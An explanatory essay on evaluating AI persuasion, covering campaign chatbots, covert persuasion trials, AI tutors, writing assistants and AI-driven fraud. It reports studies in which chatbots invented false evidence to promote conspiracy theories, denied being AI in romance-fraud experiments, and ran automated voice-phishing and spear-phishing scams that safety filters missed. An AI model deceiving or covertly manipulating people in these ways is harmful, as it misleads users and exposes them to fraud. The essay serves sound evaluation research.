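People tell chatbots things they would not write on a campaign's sign-up form. Marty Santalucia, a partner in Vector Political, which runs AI texting for Democrats, told CBS News about an exchange he watched live, in which a woman spent more than half an hour with one of the firm's AI agents. She knew she was talking to a digital assistant, but she described coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never shared the story with anyone.

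Campaigns can receive full transcripts of such conversations. Convos also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). An evaluator should check whether voters learn before they start that they will be scored and that people can read the transcripts, whether they can have the record deleted, and how long the campaign keeps it.

Better persuasion is a weak reason to collect personal details. In the *Science* study, information about the user added less than half a point. Argyle (2025) similarly found that when GPT-4 argued about immigration and schooling, messages tailored to the person were little more persuasive than a single generic one. Campaigns have a stronger reason to want the scores, since staff use them to decide whom to call next, but a score doesn't require a permanent record of someone's family history.

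### Who gains influence

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies and governments could buy the best systems and use them in place of professional persuaders. If everyone can buy the same systems, power could instead go to the companies that build them, because they decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

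The technology may also help outsiders. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* describes a House candidate in California whose three staff members used AI to replace nearly all of the campaign's paid software, though he still lost. The Bloomberg column estimates that a moderately funded campaign could adapt a model for persuasion and have it in contact with voters within a few weeks, for about $50,000 in computing costs. A small charity could afford this, but so could an extremist group or someone running a network of fake accounts.

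To judge concentration, an evaluator needs data from outside the conversation: how many voters use the system, who writes its instructions, and whether rival campaigns can buy the same service on the same terms. A chatbot that moves people by half a point and answers most of a country's political questions deserves more scrutiny than one that moves them by ten points and has 400 users.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

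In nearly all of these studies, researchers had people take part in a conversation about politics and asked for their opinion immediately afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

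Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, over ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One strength of the design is that the comparison group also had a chatbot, which separates the effect of covert persuasion from the effect of using AI for two months. Another is that both estimates come from one experiment, so differences between samples don't explain the gap. The open conversation also had a large effect, so it's unlikely that these people were unusually stubborn or that nobody would change their mind about the policy.

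The average doesn't distinguish weak persuasion from rare persuasion. A chatbot that waits for economic policy to come up may rarely get the chance to persuade anyone. If the topic came up for only one person in ten, an overall effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 on those people, almost as large as that of the open conversation. The overall figure is the right measure of the risk from this particular kind of covert chatbot. It is much less useful for judging the risk from a chatbot that steers conversations towards politics, or the risk to a person who asks political questions every day.

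The true effect could also be somewhat larger than the measured one because of chance. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for people's earlier answers, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for those answers would narrow it. Even the top of that range is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The two treatments also differed in other ways. An openly persuasive chatbot can fill a conversation with facts, while a covert one has to be discreet. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment concerned a single policy, and opinions about an unfamiliar local candidate may be easier to shift. The chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed. A partisan operator would push everyone in the same direction, which would waste effort on people who already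 agreed, but the effects would add up to a change in the overall vote.

### The 2026 midterms

In the American midterms, campaigns used these tools on real voters. Vector Political told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 per cent. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with his chatbot. If one in 25 of them switched, as in the American laboratory experiment, he would have gained 16 votes.

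Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that at least $187 million went on them, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

The results can't show that the advertisements failed, because nobody chose at random which candidates would have them. A campaign may spend heavily because it is already in trouble, and a Republican who lost by four points might have lost by five without the advertisements. Opponents often used AI too. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers ran an AI-made advertisement showing his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting inside a Trojan horse, while El-Sayed paid $170,000 to a company that offers AI texting. Whoever won, the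 result could not show how much either tool had contributed.

A randomised trial could measure the effect of the texts, but the obvious design would need about 8 million voters in each group. Parsi's 16 votes would be an average effect of 0.07 percentage points across everyone who received a text, and a trial would need that many voters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting so small a change in an evenly divided electorate.

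A better plan is to wait until people reply, then randomly assign them to either the campaign's chatbot or one that discusses a neutral topic. If the true effect on those people was 4 points, about 2,450 in each group would be enough to detect it, and Vector had many times that number of conversations. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would have to survey people about how they voted, but they could use official records to check whether people voted.

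### Do laboratory studies overstate the danger?

Kalla concludes that they probably do, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is the best argument for that view. Laboratory studies pay people to have conversations that nearly everyone avoids outside the lab, as the campaigns' reply rates confirm. Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Smithsonian Magazine that it will be very hard to get people even to engage with such chatbots. Those who do engage soon drift back towards their old opinions.

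Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a persuader that beats the best humans, we should see it working in the real world, and we don't. This argument is weaker than Kalla's because an effect that would take a trial of 16 million people to detect could easily go unnoticed in an election. Campaigns are also still experimenting with AI texting, according to the consultant Katie Harbath.

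The best reply to Kalla is that voters now start these conversations themselves. His covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT which Senate candidate suits them has already raised the subject and will probably pay attention to the answer. Some of the laboratory effects lasted for months and others involved real signatures and donations, so they can't be explained only by people telling researchers what they want to hear. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that current models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Campaigns pay for those advertisements because they believe even small effects can matter.

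A rough calculation shows how much AI's effect on an election depends on how many people use it for election information. Surveys put the share of American adults who have done so at between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Suppose that 36 per cent of them ask for help in choosing a candidate, as in the Yale study, and that one in 25 of those switches their vote. About 1,150 voters in every million would then switch at the lower figure and about 5,760 at the higher, enough to overturn leads of about 2,300 and 11,500 votes respectively.

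Both figures are close to a worst case. The Yale participants used chatbots every week and were taking part in a study about the election, so they probably asked for advice more often than other people. The calculation also assumes that every chatbot argues for the same side, but the Princeton audit before the election found that ChatGPT rarely made a recommendation and leaned slightly towards whichever party the user already supported. On present evidence, AI persuasion is unlikely to have decided any but the closest races in 2026. That would change if many more people asked for advice and one widely used chatbot favoured the same party in most of its answers.

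## Judging persuasion in education

A school's AI tutor has to persuade pupils, because learning often means doing work they would rather avoid. Those pupils are also still forming their opinions about history and politics.

Suppose Nadia, who is 14, uses an AI tutor that her school requires for maths and history. On Monday she asks for the solution to an equation. The tutor replies that her first step was right and asks her to try the next one before it shows her anything. On Tuesday she asks whether the United States needed to drop atomic bombs on Japan in 1945 to end the war. The tutor's reply about the equation is meant to make her work, while its answer about the bombs may shape what she believes.

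Persuading Nadia to work is a success if she learns something that lasts without the AI tutor. High marks earned while using the tutor are weak evidence of this, so the evaluator could give her similar equations several weeks later, with the tutor switched off, and record how long she keeps trying the hard ones.

Historians still disagree about the bombs, so the evaluator can't mark Nadia's belief right or wrong. She should be able to give the reasons for her view and state the best opposing case in terms its supporters would accept. She needs the opposing case only where informed people disagree. A tutor can tell her plainly that the Earth is round or that a conspiracy theory is false, and she needs to give only the reasons.

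### Effort and unaided performance

In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school pupils, unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised maths practice scores by 48 per cent. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that on a later exam without GPT-4, those pupils scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had access. The trial also included a tutor with safeguards based on teachers' advice. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that these safeguards reduced the loss but did not produce a gain.

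*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among American adults after sessions of about 15 minutes. In three experiments, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that could answer each problem. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: had used it / never had it | Skipped: had used it / never had it |
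|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could solve those by asking it. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the people left in the group without AI were probably better at fractions than those left in the other group. The second experiment screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

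How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the few who ignored it solved 89 per cent, which suggests that abler or keener people needed less help. Liu and colleagues also tested everyone immediately, so the effect may not last.

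Tutors designed for teaching have done better. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared a tutor called Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Pupils with the tutor scored 2.56 marks (0.33 standard deviations) higher on the final test. This is reported as an intention-to-treat effect, which should cover every pupil assigned to either group, but 30.7 per cent of the 929 pupils never took that test. For dropout to explain the whole difference, the missing Medly pupils would have had to score about 9 marks less than those who stayed, with no such gap in the other group. That is unlikely, but a smaller gap could still have inflated the result.

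*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and Eedi, a maths platform, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from Google's LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. Human tutoring is a demanding baseline, but the trial was small and the companies were testing their own products.

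*Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The study did not assign students at random, so its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, but it covers nearly three years of ordinary use.

A trial of a whole tutor measures the combined effect of its encouragement and its explanations. To measure the effect of the encouragement alone, an evaluator could give a second group the same tutor without the praise, reminders and requests to try again. Telling Nadia that her teacher will be ashamed of her might keep her working for another ten minutes, but it would still be a process harm.

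### Four tests for indoctrination

Suppose the tutor answers Nadia's history question by explaining that an invasion would have killed a great many people and that Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bomb. It concludes that the bombs were necessary. It doesn't mention that the Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two bombs, which some historians think mattered more to Japan's surrender. In the quiz at the end, Nadia gets a mark for answering that the bombs were necessary.

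Philosophers of education have proposed four ways to tell whether such a lesson is indoctrination.

A teacher fails the intention test if they want the pupil to hold a belief whatever the evidence. The test is hard to apply to a language model, but an evaluator can read the instructions the school and the company gave the model. The lesson fails if either of them told the model to defend the bombing at all costs. Otherwise it passes, even though Nadia reads exactly the same words. A sincere teacher who teaches a dogma without realising it also passes.

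Under the method test, teaching is indoctrination if it bypasses the pupil's reasoning. The quiz fails this test because it rewards a conclusion on a disputed question regardless of how Nadia reached it. The test is too broad on its own, since small children learn many things by repetition before they can follow the reasons.

The content test looks for doctrines, meaning contested claims that a teacher presents as settled. "The bombs were necessary" is one, while the date of the surrender is not. The test misses cases where a teacher drills a well-supported claim into pupils so hard that they could never revise it.

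The result test is whether the pupil ends up with a closed mind. A transcript can't show this, so the evaluator would tell Nadia about the Soviet declaration of war and ask whether it changes her view. If she weighs it and still thinks the bombs were necessary, the lesson passes. If she says it can't matter because the tutor has already given the right answer, the lesson may have closed her mind, although she may have been just as stubborn before.

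The lesson therefore fails on method and content regardless of anyone's intent, and its result is unknown until someone tests Nadia. The method and result tests are the most useful for AI tutors because an evaluator can apply them without access to the company's plans. They also correspond to process harm and outcome harm, respectively.

### Slant without an instruction to persuade

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether history summaries can shift opinions even when nobody has asked the model to persuade. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. The summaries were either taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o with a default, liberal or conservative framing. The GPT-4o summaries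 were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

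The default summary came from a model told only to act as a historian and teacher. It moved readers' answers to the left by an average of 0.10 points, equivalent to one reader in ten answering a single step further left. The effect was statistically significant in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The true effect may therefore be very close to zero.

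The comparison also doesn't show which text was slanted, because Wikipedia has its own emphases. The researchers found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, even when it wasn't given the role of historian. But the experiment covered only two events and one model from 2024, and it measured opinions right after people read the texts.

AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, includes a warning that these modest effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Nobody has tested that here, and there is some reason to doubt it, since eight weeks of covert argument barely moved opinions in the political experiment. But the effects might still compound for a pupil on a history course, who studies the subject every week and has to remember the material.

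Schools may have good reasons to use AI-written historical summaries even if they can sway readers' opinions. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people who read such summaries did better on knowledge tests than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia. An evaluator should therefore measure knowledge and opinion together. Evaluators could also ask historians who disagree with one another what they would add to a summary. If only one side has much to add, the summary probably leans toward the other.

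### Writing assistants and their users' opinions

Pupils also form opinions while they write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

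Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, investigated how this happens. They interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions to them, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before people had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and began judging the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions that criticised it because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could delete anything.

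The topics the assistant suggested strongly predicted the topics of the essays, even after the researchers accounted for suggestions people had accepted word for word. Part of this link may run the other way, because the model bases its suggestions on what the person has already typed. The assistant was also an old model instructed to take sides, so the study is better evidence of how suggestions influence writers than of how often today's assistants influence them.

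An essay written with AI help is poor evidence of what a pupil thinks. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs about their political views and were asked to edit them until they were right. They changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Many of the paragraphs may already have been accurate, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models altered the claims in essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

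An evaluator could test an assistant for schools by randomly assigning pupils to write with or without it and asking for their opinions before and after. A week later, the pupils would argue both sides on paper. Warning pupils about bias does not replace this test. *Train Yourself as an LLM* cites an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues as evidence that such warnings do not reliably reduce an assistant's influence.

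### Teaching people to resist persuasion

Training might do more than a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, 141 American adults spent about 15 minutes playing a game in which they acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated model answers, and chose between replies to earn a higher reward. Some of the examples showed how a model learns to use emotional appeals and tailor messages to a person. Another 133 watched a video about the history of AI instead.

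Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second recommended hotels and favoured certain "featured" ones, and the third tried to get money by any means, without offering a specific cause. No real money changed hands.

| Request | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the game |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
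| Choose the featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| Pay the chatbot for no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| All three together | 59.4% | 48.2% |

None of the three differences was significant by itself. Combined and adjusted for background and scenario, they gave an odds ratio of 0.58 (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 0.99), which was only just significant.

The larger problem is that the game made people resist the charity about as much as the swindler. The gap between the share who would donate and the share who would pay the third chatbot was 43.5 percentage points after the video and 43.0 after the game. By this measure, people had become harder to persuade but no better at telling a good request from a bad one. The researchers acknowledge this as a possible limitation.

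The amounts look more encouraging. After the game, average hypothetical donations rose from $47 to $50, while average payments to the third chatbot fell from $20 to $11, counting everyone asked, including those who refused. But only 11 people in each group agreed to pay that chatbot, so a few people could have caused the fall.

The researchers also see a sign of discernment in the hotel scenario, where people who had played the game rated the chatbot as more truthful (6.17 out of 7, compared with 5.31). But the question used for this rating asked whether they had enough information to decide, and they had talked to the chatbot for over two minutes longer on average, which might explain the higher score.

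It is unclear why the game worked, if it did. The game raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Pupils taught only to refuse would do well on a test made up entirely of scams. A better test would pair each dishonest request with an honest one on the same subject, such as appeals from an invented and a real medical charity, and measure how much more often pupils accept the honest one. Lessons could use the same pairs, so that pupils practise asking what the evidence is and who gains, and sometimes decide to say yes.

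### When the learner is a child

The experiments on history summaries, writing assistants and resistance training mostly or entirely involved adult volunteers, so we don't know whether children's views would shift more or less. But Nadia differs from those volunteers in several ways that are good reasons to be stricter.

An adult can agree to use a persuasive chatbot and close it when it becomes annoying. Nadia's school decides for her, perhaps with her parents' permission. Their permission can make the arrangement legitimate, but it doesn't show that she accepts it, so the school should explain to her what the tutor is meant to do and ask whether she objects. If she does, she needs an alternative she can choose without losing marks, such as a worksheet or a lesson with a teacher.

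The tutor also carries the school's authority. One adult interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said they began to believe the assistant because its sentences sounded like those of someone who had researched the topic. A 14-year-old has even more reason to trust a tutor that her teachers chose and that marks her work. She may also give the answer she thinks is expected, so someone other than the tutor should ask for her opinion, and her answer should not affect her grade.

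Compulsory use also increases the total effect. Most people ignore a campaign's chatbot, but nearly every pupil in a class has to use the school's AI tutor. Teachers are biased too, but a pupil has many teachers over the years, and their biases partly cancel out. If thousands of schools buy the same AI tutor, all their pupils may get the same slant, so a shift too small to matter for one pupil could still be worth correcting.

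In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids the promotion of partisan political views in state-maintained schools and requires these schools to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views on political issues. A school that uses an AI tutor to teach these issues should check the tutor's lessons against this standard as carefully as it would a teacher's. The tutor may word its answers differently for each pupil, so the school should read a sample of what pupils saw.

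## Judging deceptive persuasion

An attempt at deceptive persuasion is a process harm even if it fails, and success adds further harm. A caller who poses as a bank to rob a hundred pensioners has done something wrong even if they all hang up, and so has anyone who sets up a chatbot to do it.

The evaluator should therefore measure how often a system tries to deceive, how often it refuses, how many of its claims are false and how much its victims lose. Even a low success rate can mean many victims when a system is used at scale. If a scam call fools only one listener in 1,000, a small trial may well find no victims, but a gang that made two million calls would defraud about 2,000 people.

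### Mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

In a hypothetical case, Walter asks an investment firm's chatbot whether he could lose money in the firm's bond fund, and it falsely replies that he can't. Walter's loss would be the same whether the reply was a mistake or deliberate, but the remedy would differ. The firm can correct a mistake by giving the chatbot better information. If the chatbot makes false claims because they bring in deposits, it will probably make others after the firm has corrected this one.

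A single reply rarely shows whether a falsehood is deliberate, so the evaluator can start with the chatbot's instructions. If the firm told the chatbot to assure nervous customers that a risky fund is safe, the falsehood is deliberate and the firm is responsible. The absence of such an instruction proves less, because training that rewarded the chatbot for getting customers to deposit money could have produced the same reply.

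The evaluator can also ask the same model Walter's question in several fresh conversations, without the sales goal. If it answers correctly nearly every time, ignorance doesn't explain what it told Walter. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, a mistake is more likely.

Comparing audiences also helps. If the chatbot tells 40 of 200 users who say they are new to investing that the fund is safe, but only 2 of 200 who say they are accountants, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbot might be simplifying for beginners, but careless simplification should sometimes exaggerate the risk too. If the errors nearly always favour the firm, that suggests they serve the firm's goal.

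*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of such evidence. When the researchers told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, 22.8 per cent of its supporting claims were false. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, the share fell to 5.9 per cent, so the model could have avoided most of the falsehoods. After each conversation, a second copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. These rebuttals are weaker evidence of what the first copy could have known, because the second copy had the transcript and was told to look for errors.

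An evaluator can call such claims deceptive without deciding whether the model has intentions, as long as the claims served a goal and the model could have avoided making them.

### How true statements can mislead

Checking every sentence for truth is not enough. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a persuader can influence someone's decisions without lying.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation.

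With 100 defendants, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. With no investigation, each defendant has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty, so the judge acquits all 100.
2. A perfect investigation would identify the 30 guilty defendants, and she would convict those 30.
3. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share *q* of the innocent ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, then gives:

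   probability of guilt after an incriminating result = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

4. The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7*q* to be no more than 0.3. The largest possible *q* is therefore 3/7.
5. At that value, the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 3/7 × 70 = 30 innocent ones. The judge convicts 60 people and acquits 40.

The prosecutor can't do any better, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and there are only 30 guilty defendants. A stricter judge who required a 90 per cent probability of guilt would limit him to 30 / 0.9, or about 33 convictions.

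The investigation changes 60 verdicts, but the judge is no more accurate than before. She is right about 70 defendants (the 30 guilty ones and the 40 she acquits), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. An evaluator can test a chatbot the same way by comparing how well people decide after its message, with no message, and with all the relevant evidence.

The prosecutor doesn't strictly deceive this judge, because she knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. But a chatbot's users seldom know how it chose its facts. If the judge wrongly thought that the investigation incriminated only one innocent person in ten, she would put the probability of guilt at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 81 per cent, when it was actually 50 per cent. If the prosecutor encouraged that mistake, he would be deceiving her, even though every report she received was true.

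Language models can learn this kind of persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used tests based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory and found that stronger models were better at shifting a listener's stance. Training also made a small Llama model about as good as much larger ones. However, the listeners were language models, and the 45 people in the study only judged from transcripts whether the listeners' changes of mind were reasonable. Cheng and You also propose measuring how much each message reveals about the truth, given the conversation so far. In principle, this measure could detect a chatbot that withholds information without making a false claim.

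### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

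On average, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when promoting a false theory as when debunking one. In the first experiment, a version with nearly all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when debunking one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Very large changes were more common with debunking, which moved 16 per cent of people in the first experiment by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for promotion.

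The table gives the results for the chatbots that had orders to promote the theories.

| Model and instructions | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
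| Claude Opus 4.6, free to invent evidence | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4, free to invent evidence | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to invent evidence | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2, free to invent evidence | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by more than half, while debunking remained about as effective as before. In some conversations, the model told to be accurate did not promote the theory and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. By a rough calculation, these conversations account for about three points of the seven-point reduction in promotion's effect, and weaker persuasion in the other conversations accounts for the rest. The researchers compared separate groups of recruits and did not preregister this experiment as they did the others, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due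 to chance.

Accurate claims still misled people. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues note that fact-checkers can't flag true claims that a chatbot has selected to mislead people.

GPT-5.2 had permission to lie but rarely did. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6 per cent. An evaluator should record these outcomes separately, because a test that counted only explicit refusals would have missed most of the conversations in which GPT-5.2 didn't promote the theory. The other three new models mostly promoted it as instructed.

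The rate of false claims was a poor guide to harm. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Claude raised belief more. Participants' opinions of the chatbot were also a poor guide. In the first experiment, they rated the promoter's arguments as stronger than the debunker's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the promoter.

The false beliefs were easy to correct, at least immediately. In the first experiment, participants learned that the chatbot had misled them and then talked to the second copy of GPT-4o. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. These conditions were very favourable, because outside a study few people are told they were deceived and given a point-by-point rebuttal right after it happens.

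Promotion also had less effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. People may be more careful with their reputations than with their private beliefs. All the participants were undecided at the start, so the results don't show how easily a chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic.

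### When "maybe" counts as yes

How researchers count compliance can change the result of a fraud study several-fold. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), 4,100 American adults listened to recordings or read transcripts of scam calls made by either people or AI voice systems. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 per cent of participants would or might comply with the AI callers. The figure was 36.1 per cent for calls that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress.

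Those figures include people who answered "maybe" as well as those who answered "yes". *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work*, an article by Help Net Security, reports that only 6.5 per cent of those who heard the cloned relative said yes, while another 29.6 per cent were unsure. The headline figure is therefore more than five times the share who agreed.

Evaluators could reasonably include people who answer "maybe" in an estimate of harm, since staying on the line gives the fraudster another chance. But some of those people would have hung up or rung the relative back. Evaluators should publish the "yes", "maybe" and "no" counts separately and explain which ones they include in any estimate.

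Even 6.5 per cent is not an estimate of how many people would lose money. Participants judged somebody else's call, and may have been more careful than a real victim because they didn't feel the panic of receiving it themselves. The cloned voice belonged to a researcher they didn't know, and a daughter's voice might be far more convincing. On the other hand, participants risked no money by saying yes in a survey, which may have made them readier to do so. The researchers had also edited out the AI systems' refusals, disclaimers and beeps, so the calls were smoother than those a criminal could get from some commercial products.

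Recognising an AI voice offered little protection. Participants identified 70.3 per cent of the AI callers correctly but also took about two in three of the human callers for machines, so they were mostly just suspicious of callers in general. How persuasive a caller seemed best predicted whether participants said they would comply, and how human the voice sounded made no difference after adjusting for the other ratings. The same participants rated the callers' persuasiveness and said whether they would comply, which limits what that link shows.

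Heiding and colleagues think the main danger at present is that AI makes scam calls cheap, not that it is superhumanly persuasive. They calculate that scam calls made by people would lose money at American wages, while several of the AI systems would make a profit. According to the Help Net Security article, however, large scam operations in South-East Asia pay far less than American wages and were profitable long before AI. The article also points out that the study's profits are so thin that a slightly lower success rate would wipe them out. The cost argument is broadly sound, but the exact profit figures deserve little weight.

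### Phishing and false romance

Emails allow a test closer to real behaviour, because researchers can send a harmless link and record who clicks on it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email with 101 participants. Ordinary scam emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click, compared with 54 per cent for emails personalised by either human experts or an AI, and 56 per cent for AI emails with some human help. Each group had only about 25 people, too few to show that AI is as good as an expert, but the gap between personalised and ordinary emails is unlikely to be due to chance. A click is also only the first step towards a loss. The study estimates that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, mainly by cutting its cost.

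In romance fraud, the fraudster builds trust over weeks or months before steering the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking, and five people who had been defrauded. In one compound with about 300 staff, 87 per cent of the workers handled only the early conversations, which language models could largely take over. Some operations already used language models.

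In an experiment, 22 people exchanged messages for a week with a human and a language model, believing that both were human. Participants trusted the model more, and 46 per cent (10 people) complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent (4 people) for the human. With so few participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain. No one lost any savings, so the experiment did not show financial harm. Still, a week-long test can measure how trust builds up over time, which a one-off trial misses.

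Three widely used safety filters detected none of the romance-fraud dialogues. Friendly messages about someone's day are harmless on their own, so an evaluator who judged each message separately would report no problem. Evaluators should instead assess the whole relationship, including who the speaker claims to be. Gressel and colleagues also found that models from all the major companies they tested would deny being an AI. An automated test can easily count these false denials.

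### What official loss figures can tell an evaluator

The FBI's internet crime centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Online fraud accounted for 452,868 of the complaints and $17.7 billion of the losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that 22,364 complaints were related to AI. These complaints involved $893 million in losses, about 4 per cent of all reported losses.

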